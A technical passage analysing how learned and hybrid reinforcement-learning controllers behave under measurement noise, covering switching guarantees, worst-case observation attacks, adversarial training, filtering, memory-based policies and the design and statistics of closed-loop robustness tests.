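as a Lyapunov function. As the system approaches the target of q, V̂_q rises and L falls. A switch selects a policy with a higher current value, which is supposed to lower L again. A separate argument shows that the minimum time is always positive. Just after a switch, no other policy has a higher value at the measured state, and because the predicted values change continuously, it takes some time for another policy to become better by the fraction μ.

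This second argument rules out arbitrarily fast switching, but it does not show that the system reaches a target. A system that switches every half second can stay between two targets forever. In the simulation, the simple highest-value rule can switch at most once every 0.05 seconds, and it still chatters. The argument also does not depend on the size of the noise, so it would apply even if the errors were large enough to make the measurements useless.

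Guaranteeing that the system reaches its target requires either a limit on the number of switches or a measure of progress that switching does not undo. Sanfelice, Teel and Goebel take this approach in *Supervising a Family of Hybrid Controllers for Robust Global Asymptotic Stabilization*. Their supervisor requires controllers that it can schedule to move the system towards a desirable region, and their proof relies on stability being preserved through a finite number of events.

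L, the intended measure of progress in the theorem of de Priester and Sanfelice, can rise when the controller switches policies. Suppose the old policy has a current value of −0.30 and a peak of −0.05, and the new one has a current value of −0.28 and a peak of 0. The new policy has the higher current value, but L, the peak minus the current value, rises from 0.25 to 0.28. Equal peaks would prevent this, but learned networks are unlikely to have exactly equal peaks. For noise-free convergence, the current value V̂_q(z) is a better measure because, under the theorem's assumptions, it rises during the motion and at every switch.

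Several technical gaps are also fairly easy to close. The jump set is not closed as written because it leaves out states where two policies tie. Adding these states causes no problems because the minimum time after a switch is positive. The timer can grow without limit, which makes the target set unbounded, but capping the timer fixes this. The minimum time can change abruptly when a predicted ratio just touches μ, so the jump map must include both times.

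The target set must also match the stored policy. If the system starts at −1 with the policy for 1 active and half a second left on the timer, it travels to about −0.21 before it can turn back. A system that starts at a target therefore stays near it only if the controller also starts with the right policy or with a timer that has already run out.

The assumption that value decreases with distance is harder to repair, because it fails in the example with two targets even when the values are exact. In that example, the reward is −c times the distance to the *nearest* target, for some constant c, and a reward one second later counts only 12% as much as an immediate one. By a hand calculation, the policy for the target at 1 has a value of about −0.32c from z = 0. From z = −1, which is twice as far from that target, the value is higher, at about −0.23c, or −0.18c if the action cannot exceed 1.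 This is because the system starts at the other target, where the penalty is small at first. If the system follows this policy from −1, the value therefore falls before it rises.

The theorem therefore does not cover the example that illustrates it, although a different proof might. For any other trained controller, someone would have to check whether the networks meet the theorem's conditions. Smooth activation functions guarantee continuity, but no training method ensures that a learned value rises all the way to the target. Even a network with a small error could have a local peak along the route.

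### How long the timer has to run

De Priester and Sanfelice's guideline is that d_max should exceed ε divided by the system's highest speed. This condition is necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient, since the comparison with Sontag's strategy gave at least twice that time. The guideline also doesn't account for the effect of noise on the action.

In the example with two targets, noise of 0.3 and a top speed of 1 give a recommended minimum of 0.3 seconds. Suppose the system is at z = −0.3 and an error of +0.3 makes the controller choose the policy for the target at 1. To rule out a reversal, the system must pass z = 0.3. With exact measurements during the crossing, this takes at least 0.62 seconds. If the error stays at +0.3, it also reduces the policy's action from 1 − z to 0.7 − z, and the crossing takes ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92 seconds. The 0.5 seconds used in the simulation meets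 the recommendation but is shorter than both crossing times.

Because of this, even the alternating signal from the test can keep the controller switching between the two policies. Suppose the sampling time is 0.05 seconds and the system starts at z = −0.25 with an error of +0.3. The measurement is 0.05, so the controller selects the policy for 1. When the timer runs out after ten samples, the error is +0.3 again and the controller keeps that policy. One sample later, z is about 0.28 and the error is −0.3. The measurement is about −0.02, so the controller switches to the policy for −1. After another 0.55 seconds, z is about −0.26, the error is +0.3, and the cycle repeats.

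By this calculation, runs that start between about −0.30 and −0.21 never reach a target if the signal begins with +0.3. The published runs did converge, so either none of them started in this range or the simulated controller differs in some detail from the one assumed in the calculation. A test with closely spaced starts between −0.3 and 0.3 would show which explanation is right. Increasing d_max to 0.6 seconds would break this cycle, but noise that follows the state would still require about 0.92 seconds.

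The recommendation for μ has a similar weakness. The recommended μ is above εL_V/V_ref, where L_V is the steepest slope of any value estimate and V_ref is a typical size of the values. This allows for the effect of noise on only one estimate, but the controller compares two. At a critical state the two estimates slope in opposite directions, so a measurement error can change their difference by as much as 2εL_V.

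### Four targets in a plane

In the task with four targets, de Priester and Sanfelice put the targets at (−1, 0.2), (−0.1, 1), (0.9, −0.1) and (−0.4, −0.9). The ripples in the reward can make an indirect route more rewarding than a straight one. The theorem's assumption about the values is no more plausible here than on the line, so the results rest on simulations alone.

With d_max = 0.5 seconds and μ = 0.15, the predictive timer succeeded from every tested start under alternating errors of 0.1 in each coordinate. The fixed timer also ran for 0.5 seconds, but it could trap the system near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25).

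A hand calculation suggests how the fixed-timer controller gets trapped. In half a second, each policy moves the system 39% of the way to its target. If the controller alternates between the policies for the upper target, (−0.1, 1), and the lower one, (−0.4, −0.9), the system settles into a cycle between about (−0.21, 0.28) and (−0.29, −0.18). These points are close to the reported trap. The cycle can occur without noise, provided the value estimates favour the lower target at the upper point and the upper target at the lower point.

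If a third policy is clearly better somewhere between the two points, the system passes that place before a fixed timer allows a switch. The predictive timer can end the minimum time there, allowing a switch to the third policy.

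## Searching for the worst noise, and whether retraining or filtering helps

Random errors seldom form the patterns that hold a system near a critical point, so a fragile controller can pass many tests with random noise. The alternative is to use an optimisation program to search for the errors, within the permitted bound, that make the whole run go as badly as possible.

### Changing the measurement but not the state

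*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this purpose. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R, a discount factor γ and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of permitted measurements for each state and a rule ν, called the adversary, that picks one of them. The policy acts on ν(s), while the reward and the next state still depend on the true s. In the earlier notation, ν(s) is z + m, and B(s) contains every measurement within ε of z.

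For a fixed memoryless policy, the lowest expected return V(s) that the adversary can force satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Starting with V = 0 and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side converges to the answer. Each repetition looks one step further ahead.

The system in the earlier hand calculation moves 0.05 per step towards whichever side of the critical point it measures itself to be on, with noise of at most 0.03. Suppose it receives a reward of −1 per step until it is 0.5 from the critical point, with γ = 0.99. From x = 0.025, the return is about −9.6 with exact measurements and −100 with the worst noise, which alternates in sign as before, so the system never escapes.

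A table of values is impractical for a robot with 17 state variables. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore treat the search as a separate reinforcement-learning problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The fixed policy and the controlled system together form the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the measurement error, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. They train the adversary with PPO, which requires running the policy but not looking inside its network.

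### Attacking one action or the whole return

A greedy search takes less computation. At each moment it picks the measurement error that changes the current action most, ignoring later effects. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack from the 2020 paper does this by maximising the difference between the policy's action distributions at the true and altered measurements, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

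The greedy search can miss failures at a critical point. Suppose the earlier cart, which has to leave its track and whose velocity equals its measured position, is at y = 0.05, and the noise is at most 0.1. A constant error of −0.05 would hold the cart there forever, but the greedy search never picks that error, because −0.1 and +0.1 both change the action twice as much. The search could pick either of these. If it keeps picking +0.1, the cart leaves the track after 41 steps, compared with 62 without noise.

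The greedy search does better when the policy is abrupt. Within ε of the critical point, the largest possible change to the action is to reverse it, which also holds the system in place.

An adversary trained on the return can find the −0.05 error because it gets credit for the time the cart loses later. In the 2021 experiments, earlier attacks could stop a simulated runner, while the learned noise made it run backwards.

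### Random and worst-case noise on the same policies

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) report a comparison on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained PPO policies with four random seeds, then added noise of at most ε to each component of the measured state. One part of their learned attack, PA-AD, learns which change of action would do the most harm, and the other computes a measurement error that produces it. The table gives the mean discounted return, which was 421.5 without noise.

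| ε in each component | Random noise | Greedy attack (MAD) | Learned attack (PA-AD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 415.0 | 336.7 | 338.3 |
| 0.10 | 382.9 | 224.6 | 168.0 |
| 0.15 | 368.3 | 162.1 | 100.3 |
| 0.20 | 321.8 | 117.1 | 22.3 |

At ε = 0.05, random noise reduces the return by less than 2%, well within the variation between runs, while the greedy attack reduces it by 20%. At ε = 0.20, random noise reduces the return by 24%, the greedy attack by 72% and the learned attack by 95%. Testing with random noise alone would have made these policies look far more robust than they are. But the attacks adapt to the state at every step, which a real sensor's errors seldom do, so the 95% loss does not predict performance on a real robot.

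The same ε can also have very different effects depending on which measurement it applies to. In another test, Chen and colleagues added a constant error of 0.4 to one measurement at a time on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The total reward was 3548 without the error, 3584 with the error on the torso's angle, and 415 with the error on the torso's angular velocity.

One harmful signal proves that a policy is fragile, because anyone can replay it. But a search can miss harmful signals, so finding none doesn't prove that the policy is robust. For example, the learned attack reduced the return of policies trained with WocaR-PPO to 324.8 at ε = 0.05 but only to 328.4 at ε = 0.10. Every error allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the true worst case cannot improve as ε grows. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the search at 0.10 did not find anything worse.

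Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, report a clearer case with a DQN policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their score is the average return over noise sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack. An attack that computes its error in a single step reduced the score to 0.79, while one that refines its error over ten steps, which should make it stronger, reduced it only to 0.85.

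Neither experiment has an obstacle or another known critical point, so the losses show general sensitivity to noise. A search for critical-point failures should choose the starting state as well as the noise. On the circle, noise of 0.1 radians can hold the system from only about 3% of starting states, so even a perfect adversary would hardly reduce the average return over random starts.

### What retraining can change

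The simplest ways of training on noisy measurements often make a controller worse. In the 2020 experiments, PPO policies trained under attack mostly failed to learn their tasks. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 study of balancing a pole on a cart, in which controllers trained with measurement noise did worse than those trained without it at every noise level tested.

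More elaborate methods do better. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper, penalises the largest change in the mean action that a permitted measurement error can cause. ATLA-PPO, from the 2021 paper, alternates between training the adversary and training the policy. WocaR-PPO takes into account an estimate of the worst-case return. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains that computing this estimate needs no extra runs.

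In the HalfCheetah tests of Chen and colleagues, the most harmful noise found at ε = 0.20 lowered SA-PPO's return by only 11.6 points, from 349.4. WocaR-PPO lost 44.4 of its 331.4 points, and ATLA-PPO lost 259.1 of 345.7. Robustness involved a tradeoff, since all three had noise-free returns 17% to 21% below ordinary PPO's 421.5. The results also depend on the task. On Walker2d, a simulated walker, SA-PPO lost 128.9 points at the same ε.

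De Priester and colleagues argue in the MultiHyRL paper that such methods cannot remove failures caused by an obstacle. Training changes the network's weights, but the policy remains either a continuous function of the measurement or a memoryless choice among discrete actions. The impossibility proofs cover every policy of both kinds, including any that training produces.

Penalising changes in the action can conflict with the task, because the action has to reverse near a critical point. The penalty makes the action change less steeply with the measured state, which helps against alternating errors but slows the escape when measurements are exact. Noise that depends on the state can still keep the system near that point.

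The guarantee behind SA-PPO is also empty there for an abrupt policy. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that the lost return is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted error can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an error can reverse the action, D is 1. For γ = 0.99, the bound is then about 19,800 R_max, although no return can fall by more than 200 R_max.

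The argument of de Priester and colleagues holds for guarantees that cover every starting position, but a memoryless policy can sometimes give a guarantee that covers fewer. Suppose a vehicle moves forward at speed 1 and can steer sideways at speed 1. An obstacle 1.5 ahead extends 0.5 to each side of the centre line, and measurements of the vehicle's sideways position y are off by at most 0.1. The policy "steer left while the measured y is below 0.7, otherwise drive straight" avoids the obstacle from every start between y = −0.5 and y = 0.5. The vehicle keeps steering left at least until its true y reaches 0.6, which takes at most 1.1 units of time, and it doesn't reach the obstacle's near edge until time 1.5.

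Adversarial training could plausibly find this policy, because under noise a longer route around one side is better than a collision. The policy fails if the vehicle can also start 0.6 in front of the obstacle at y = −0.4, where there isn't enough room to pass on the left. A policy that also handles those starts has to steer right in some places, so there is again a boundary between steering left and steering right.

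Random actions can also partly protect a policy. The 2020 paper includes a three-state example in which an adversary reduces the return of the best ordinary policy to zero but cannot affect a policy that acts at random. The same idea works near a critical point. Suppose the noise is at most 0.1 and each step is 0.05 long. The policy tosses a coin to choose between the two directions when the measured distance from the critical point is at most 0.2, and otherwise moves outwards. If the system is within 0.1 of the point, the policy tosses the coin whatever the error. Farther out, an error can at worst make the policy toss the coin again instead of moving outwards.

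The system therefore eventually escapes, whatever the noise. Escaping from the critical point takes at most 49 steps on average, or 2.45 units of time at a sampling time of 0.05. At the same speed and a sampling time of 0.001, the average can be as long as 91 units, because the many tiny random steps mostly cancel. In either case, a vehicle that reaches its obstacle after 1.5 units would often crash.

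De Priester and colleagues compare MultiHyRL with ordinary PPO, so their simulations don't test their claim about adversarial training. The HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d experiments don't test it either, since nothing in those tasks forces a choice between two routes. A direct test would train a policy against a learned adversary on a task with an obstacle, then search over starting states and noise for runs in which it gets stuck.

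### Perturbing the actuator during training

Venkataraman and Seiler reported in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that perturbations during training can restore a different kind of robustness, the stability margin, which measures how much the controlled system can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. Their main example is an unstable linear system, published by John Doyle in 1978, whose optimal controller has very small margins.

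The best of 100,000 random settings of a four-parameter controller had a cost only 8% above the optimum, but a 0.6% increase in the strength of the system's response to the controller's actions made the loop unstable. When the search was repeated with the actions multiplied by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, raising b from 0 to 0.5 increased both the stability margins and the cost. The same happened with a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

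Stronger random disturbances to the system's motion had the opposite effect and reduced the margins in Doyle's example. Such disturbances enter the loop from outside, while a change in the actuator's strength alters the loop itself. Training perturbations therefore have to resemble those the controller will meet. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about testing: robustness to one change does not ensure robustness to another, even when both affect the same part of the problem.

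### Filtering the measurements

Using a good filter to reduce noise before it reaches the policy does not by itself make a closed loop robust. The optimal controller in Doyle's example includes a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement. Its loop still becomes unstable if the actuator's response is 0.07% stronger than expected.

The simplest filter is a moving average of the last n measurements. If the errors are independent, this divides their typical size by √n, so averaging nine measurements reduces it to a third. The worst case does not improve, because a constant error passes through unchanged. The average also lags behind the true position by (n − 1)/2 samples. With nine measurements, a sampling time of 0.05 and a speed of 1, the lag is 0.2 units of distance.

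Near a critical point, the filtered position can still alternate between the two sides. For example, if the abrupt policy again takes steps of 0.05 and the errors make its measurements alternate between −0.005 and 0.005, the average of the last three measurements always has the same sign as the newest one. The policy therefore takes the same steps as it would without a filter and stays trapped.

Averaging two measurements cancels these alternating errors, so this filter could pass a test that uses only them. But it fails against a slower pattern. If the system starts at the critical point and the errors repeat the sequence 0, −0.06, 0, +0.06, the system moves back and forth between −0.05 and 0.05 forever.

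In their 2026 benchmark, Mohan and colleagues tested a filter that takes a moving average of three measurements. It helped most on the spacecraft task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, where it raised the score under the ten-step attack from 0.59 to 0.75. For DQN, it raised the score under the single-step attack only from 0.79 to 0.81. These attacks were designed for the policy without the filter, so noise designed for the filtered controller might do more damage.

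On a highway-driving task, the attacks had almost no effect on SAC, but the filter reduced its score from 1.00 to about 0.54. Mohan and colleagues attribute such losses to distortion of the measurements by these defences. Delay may also contribute, because a car that reacts to an average of past positions reacts late.

### Recurrent policies

A recurrent network stores numbers from one step to the next, so it could learn to choose a side and keep to it. Ordinary training does little to encourage this when the measurements are exact and contain the full state, because the past then adds no useful information.

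A small example in the 2021 paper shows how much memory can help. A policy has to cross a grid to a target without stepping into traps, and the adversary can report any neighbouring cell as the current one. The policy that is best without noise repeatedly runs into a trap. A planning program computed a controller with eight memory states, which reached a nearly perfect score against the same adversary. But that adversary was fixed, and a new one trained against the eight-state controller might do more harm.

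Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common recurrent type. On Walker2d, memory alone raised the lowest score under six types of attack only from 1086 to 1259. When both networks were trained with ATLA, memory raised that score from 2213 to 3219. On HalfCheetah, memory without adversarial training slightly lowered the score. These scores date from 2021, and later attacks may find lower ones. Training against noise seems to make the memory useful, although these tasks do not show whether a network would learn to commit to one side of an obstacle.

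Even a recurrent network that does learn this still has part of the original problem if its stored numbers and actions change continuously with its inputs. If a policy on the circle always begins with the same stored numbers and receives exact measurements, its position after any fixed number of steps depends continuously on where it started. As with the ring of starts around an obstacle, small continuous movements cannot bring every point on the circle to the target without separating neighboring points. So after any number of steps, at least one start has led to the point opposite the target.

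Training may make such starts extremely rare, and once the stored numbers clearly favour one direction, small errors may no longer reverse that choice. Noise that depends on both the position and the stored numbers could still keep an undecided network from settling on a direction. A hysteresis controller's logic variable has no undecided value, because it jumps from one direction to the other.

Memory also makes the search for the worst noise harder. The harm an error does depends on what the controller has stored, so an adversary that sees only the position can miss the most harmful signal. An adversary used to test HyRL should therefore also see q. If the overlap in the obstacle task is only 0.11 wide, such a search could find the alternating errors that hold the vehicle in the obstacle's path.

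## Designing random and scripted closed-loop tests

Testing with random or scripted measurement errors takes less work than training an adversary. But the same controller can pass every run or fail some, depending on how the tester chooses the error pattern, the starting states, the sampling time and the definition of success.

### Two error signals of the same size

In the tests by de Priester and colleagues (2024) and de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), the error switches between +ε and −ε at every sample. De Priester and Sanfelice liken this pattern to an adversary designed to cause chattering. Independent random errors with the same maximum size are much milder. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, compares the two on the abrupt policy u = sign(x + m), where x is the signed distance from the critical point, m is the measurement error, and the system moves at speed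 v.

While x is between −ε and ε, the sign of the measurement depends only on the alternating error, so the system steps alternately right and left and makes no progress.

Now suppose the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. For x between 0 and ε, the controller steers outwards with probability (ε + x)/(2ε) and inwards with probability (ε − x)/(2ε). The average outward speed is v times the difference between these probabilities:

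vx/ε.

The distance therefore grows on average by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of roughly ε/v, which is 0.1 seconds for ε = 0.1 and v = 1. If a system starts exactly at the critical point, the noise first moves it away.

The table shows the average time until no later error can turn the system back, starting from x = 0 with ε = 0.1 and v = 1.

| Error at each sample | Δt = 0.05 s | Δt = 0.001 s |
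| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 | never | never |
| +0.1 or −0.1, by coin toss | 0.3 s | about 10 s |
| Uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.13 s | about 0.33 s |
| Always +0.1 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The coin-toss errors hold the system longer than the uniform ones because they always have the maximum size. Inside the noise range, the true position therefore has no influence on the measured sign, and the system wanders at random. Uniform errors are often small enough that the true position determines the sign. A fast, smooth vibration with a peak of 0.1 is also near zero for part of every cycle, so the distance still grows by a factor of e in about 0.16 seconds.

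"Equal size" here means equal maximum size. The uniform errors have a root-mean-square size of 0.058, compared with 0.1 for the alternating ones. Widening the uniform range to ±0.17 would make the two equal, but the system would still escape, with a growth time of 0.17 seconds.

The 2022 paper by de Priester and colleagues does not specify the pattern of the measurement errors it used, only that both controllers received the same error signal. The PPO run on the circle stayed near the critical point for 4 seconds. If the policy changed abruptly at that point, with a sampling time of 0.05 seconds, independent uniform errors would have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of holding the system there that long. So either the errors followed a pattern, or the trained policy changes gradually near that point and the system would have left slowly even without noise.

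The DQN crash raises a similar doubt. Under independent uniform errors, an abrupt policy would usually commit to one side of the obstacle after two or three samples. A crash therefore suggests patterned errors or a policy that drives straight ahead near the centre line. The 2022 paper links to its code for both tasks, and the lines that generate the noise would show whether the errors were independent.

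### Timing, phase and direction of a scripted signal

Changing only the sampling time can reverse the test result. At speed v = 1 and Δt = 0.05, alternating errors of 0.02 are below the threshold of vΔt/2 = 0.025 and cannot hold the abrupt policy. At Δt = 0.01, the threshold is 0.005, and the same errors hold the policy from every start in a strip 0.03 wide.

Changing the sampling time can also accidentally disable the test signal. In both the 2024 and 2025 papers, the error has the same sign as cos(πt/Δt). If a tester doubles the controller's sampling time but leaves the old Δt in this formula, every sample gets the same sign, and the alternating error becomes a constant offset, which cannot hold an abrupt policy in place.

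If the simulation draws a new random error at every sample, halving the sampling time also makes the noise vary twice as fast. To change only the controller, a tester has to fix how quickly the error varies in seconds, not in samples.

An error that reverses less often than every sample can still hold the abrupt policy. If the error keeps each sign for a time h, it can do this from starting positions in a strip 2ε − vh wide. For ε = 0.1 and v = 1, this strip exists whenever h is below 0.2 seconds. Slower reversals are worth testing because a controller that averages two consecutive measurements cancels an error that reverses at every sample.

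The sign of the first error also affects which starts fail. With the alternating error used earlier, which begins with +0.1, the failing starts run from −0.1 up to 0.05. If the error begins with −0.1, they run from −0.05 up to 0.1, so a vehicle that starts at 0.07 passes the first test and fails the second. The 2024 and 2025 signals always begin with the same sign.

In the 2024 signal, the errors in the two position coordinates and the heading also reverse together, so the test uses only two of the eight possible sign combinations. The 2025 test with four targets and a sampling time of 0.025 seconds also uses errors along a single diagonal, so it cannot detect chattering at a switching boundary parallel to that diagonal. Using four directions 45 degrees apart fixes most of this, because one of them is always within 22.5 degrees of the perpendicular to the boundary. At least 92% of the error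 in that direction then acts across the boundary.

### Choosing the starting states

Suppose every start in the 0.2-radian arc around the circle's critical point fails. This arc is 3.2% of the circle. If a tester draws 100 starts uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss the arc is 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. With 20 starts, it is 52%.

Evenly spaced starts are more reliable here. With 32 of them, neighbouring starts are 0.196 radians apart, so at least one always falls in the arc.

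This advantage disappears when the state has more dimensions. The 2024 plots cover an area of about 12 by 12 units, and each vehicle also has a heading. A grid of starts spaced 0.1 apart in both position coordinates, with 36 headings at each position, requires 518,400 runs. At 200 steps per run, that is about 20 times as many steps as the policy's training took. Looking for the critical states first and putting a fine grid only around them takes less compute.

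A fine grid of initial states near a critical point shows whether and where the controller fails, but it exaggerates how often the controller fails in use. To estimate that rate, a tester needs initial states drawn from the distribution expected in practice. The tester should keep these results separate from the grid results.

### What a number of clean runs can establish

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing at most k failures in n runs is

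Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. If the true p were higher, so few failures would be even less likely.

With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation gives 1% for 300 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

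The bound holds only for the distribution of starts and noise that produced the runs. The abrupt policy on the circle is again an example, with v = 1, Δt = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and 300 uniformly random starts. A run succeeds if it is within 0.2 radians of the target after 4 seconds. With independent uniform errors, all 300 runs would almost certainly succeed, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1%. With alternating errors, the strip of failing starts is 0.15 radians wide, so about seven of the 300 runs would fail.

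The runs also have to be independent. If the policy applies its mean action and the noise follows a script, a run from a given start always ends the same way, so repeating it 300 times gives no more information than running it once. The ten successful HyRL runs on the circle in 2022 were not independent random draws. Even if they had been, ten successes would only have given an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

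The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If ten independently trained networks all pass, up to 26% of such runs could still produce a network that fails.

Extra starts near the critical point can improve an estimate of the overall failure rate if the tester weights them correctly. Suppose 100 starts lie within 0.2 radians of the critical point, which is 6.4% of the circle, and another 100 lie elsewhere. If half of the near starts fail and none of the others do, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.064 × 0.5, or 3.2%. The near starts contribute a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 200 uniform starts. But 100 runs without a failure elsewhere are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in that part of the circle, so the standard error understates the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

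### Deciding what counts as success

A success criterion needs a tolerance that suits the noise. With a tolerance of 0.05, many runs would count as failures even though the cart stayed within 0.15 of its target and nothing went wrong near a critical point.

The time limit has a similar effect. On the circle, a HyRL run that starts at 1.13π and goes clockwise needs 3.55 seconds at full speed, so it fails under a 3.5-second limit and passes under a 4-second one. Letting some runs continue well past the limit and recording their arrival times helps separate slow runs from stuck ones.

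Average return can hide stuck runs almost completely. If every run on the circle takes the shorter way at full speed, the average penalty over uniformly distributed starts is 0.52. If the runs that start in the failing 3.2% of the circle instead stay where they are for 4 seconds, the average rises to about 0.60. A reader seeing only these averages might conclude that noise makes the controller slightly worse everywhere.

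A test should record both the number of switches and the number of arrivals for every run, because the number of switches does not show whether the controller reaches a target. In the 2025 example with two targets, the rapid switching near −1.6 and 1.6 was harmless. The hand-calculated cycle of the timer-based supervisor never reaches a target, yet it switches only about nine times in 5 seconds, compared with 100 times for a controller that reverses at every sample.

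### Searching for critical points

The algorithm that de Priester and colleagues use to find critical points for MultiHyRL simulates pairs of runs without noise:

1. Cover the state space with a grid of points a distance δ apart.
2. For each grid point z, draw a random vector ν whose components are uniform between −δ and δ. Simulate one run from z + ν and another from z − ν for a time T. Do this several times with new random vectors.
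3. Compute a divergence score for each pair of runs:

   d = Σ |[φ₁(t) − φ₁(0)] − [φ₂(t) − φ₂(0)]| Δt,

   where φ₁(t) and φ₂(t) are the two states at time t and the sum covers all samples up to T.
4. If d is above a threshold η, keep z and both starting points as candidates. In the last round, keep only z.
5. Group the candidates by k-means clustering, which puts nearby points into a chosen number of groups, and continue with the centres of the groups.
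6. Multiply δ by a factor below 1 and go back to step 2.

The score subtracts the starting positions, so two runs that move in parallel score 0. For the abrupt policy on a line with v = 1 and T = 1, a pair that starts on opposite sides of the critical point moves apart at speed 2 and scores about 1. A pair that starts on the same side scores 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases.

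The search must shrink its radius because a widely spaced pair can score above the threshold even if the point between them is not critical. For example, a grid point 0.1 from the boundary passes when δ is 0.2 but not when δ is 0.05, because both runs then start on the same side of the boundary.

Random pairs can miss a boundary. On a line, the nearest grid point is at most δ/2 from the critical point, so each pair at that grid point has at least a 50% chance of starting on opposite sides of the critical point. With five pairs per grid point, the chance of missing the boundary in the first round is at most about 3%.

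This method can miss critical points when the policy is shallow. Suppose the action is u = kx, limited to between −1 and 1, and the pair starts 0.01 to either side of the critical point. With k = 10 and T = 1, the score is about 0.74, and the search keeps the point. With k = 1, the score is only 0.014, and the search discards it. Reaching a score of 0.5 would take about 3.4 seconds of simulation, and longer as δ shrinks. De Priester and colleagues state that the search converges to the critical set as the sampling time goes to zero and both the simulation time and the number of clusters go to infinity, but a practical search can't reach these limits.

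Clustering can also lose critical points. If there are critical points at −1 and 1 but the algorithm forms only one group, its centre is 0. The next round searches a smaller radius around 0 and misses both points. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when critical points form a curve in front of an obstacle, because the centre of a group can lie off the curve.

The algorithm also shortens the sampling time when δ falls below it, so that the controller can react in time if it starts close to an obstacle. The later rounds therefore test a faster closed loop than the one that will run on the vehicle. Anyone using the results should repeat the paired runs at the real sampling time.

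The search uses exact measurements, so it does not test whether an overlap is wide enough for the noise. For a controller with memory, the search would also have to vary the stored values.

A tester cannot start a real robot from an arbitrary state, so De Priester and colleagues suggest taking two recorded training runs that pass close to the same grid point and comparing what happened afterwards. This works only if the training runs passed through the critical areas often enough and the tester can measure the state.

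### Lyapunov exponents and rare events

The Lyapunov exponent is a more general measure of sensitivity. If two runs start a tiny distance s₀ apart and are a distance s apart after time t, the exponent over that time is

(1/t) ln(s/s₀).

A positive value means that neighbouring runs separate exponentially, and a negative value means that they converge. Young and Pugeault (2024) applied this measure to closed loops with learned policies and found that some of these loops are chaotic, so a small change in the state has large effects later.

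The usual Lyapunov exponent is the limit over a very long run, so it detects critical points poorly. A system that leaves a critical point and settles at its target spends almost all its time at the target, so its long-run exponent is typically negative. Exponents over a short time are more useful, but their values depend on the length of time chosen. For example, under the policy u = 10x, limited to ±1, the separation between two runs that start at 0.01 and 0.011 grows by a factor of 9.5 and then stays constant, because both runs have reached top speed. The exponent is 2.3 over the first second but 0.75 over the first three seconds.

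This measure can miss an abrupt policy's sensitivity to noise. Two runs on the same side of the policy's switching point stay the same distance apart, so the exponent is zero however close they are to that point. The problem appears only when the two runs are on opposite sides. The paired search of de Priester and colleagues is designed to find such pairs, while a calculation based on the policy's slope would not find them. Exponents are therefore better suited to steep continuous policies than to DQN.

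Rare-event sampling is used to estimate very small failure probabilities under random noise. Suppose a tester wants to know how often independent uniform errors of up to 0.1 keep the abrupt policy within 0.1 of the critical point for one second, starting at x = 0 with Δt = 0.05. Every two samples, the system returns to zero with probability 1/4 and otherwise escapes. The probability that it stays for all 20 samples is therefore (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Estimating this to within about 17% by ordinary simulation would take roughly 35 million runs.

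A method called splitting divides the second into ten stages of two samples each. The tester simulates 1,000 runs of the first stage, starts 1,000 new runs from the end states of the runs that have not escaped, and repeats this for each remaining stage. Multiplying the ten observed survival rates gives an estimate with the same precision from 10,000 short runs. To define the stages for a trained network, the tester needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance from the critical set is a natural choice near an obstacle, but a poor measure can make the method miss a different route to failure.

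### Errors of real sensors

A real sensor's errors are usually neither independent nor perfectly alternating. The sensor may have a constant bias, drift slowly, deliver measurements late or lose some of them. In the one-dimensional model, these faults affect the closed loop in different ways.

A constant bias b moves both switching boundaries of a hysteresis controller by the same distance, so the width of the overlap doesn't change. If the errors lie between b − r and b + r, an overlap of 2r is enough to prevent repeated switching. For a bias of 0.08 and a variation of ±0.02, an overlap of 0.04 is enough, whereas treating the whole error as noise of magnitude 0.1 would require 0.2. The bias does shift where the system comes to rest, so it matters for the arrival tolerance.

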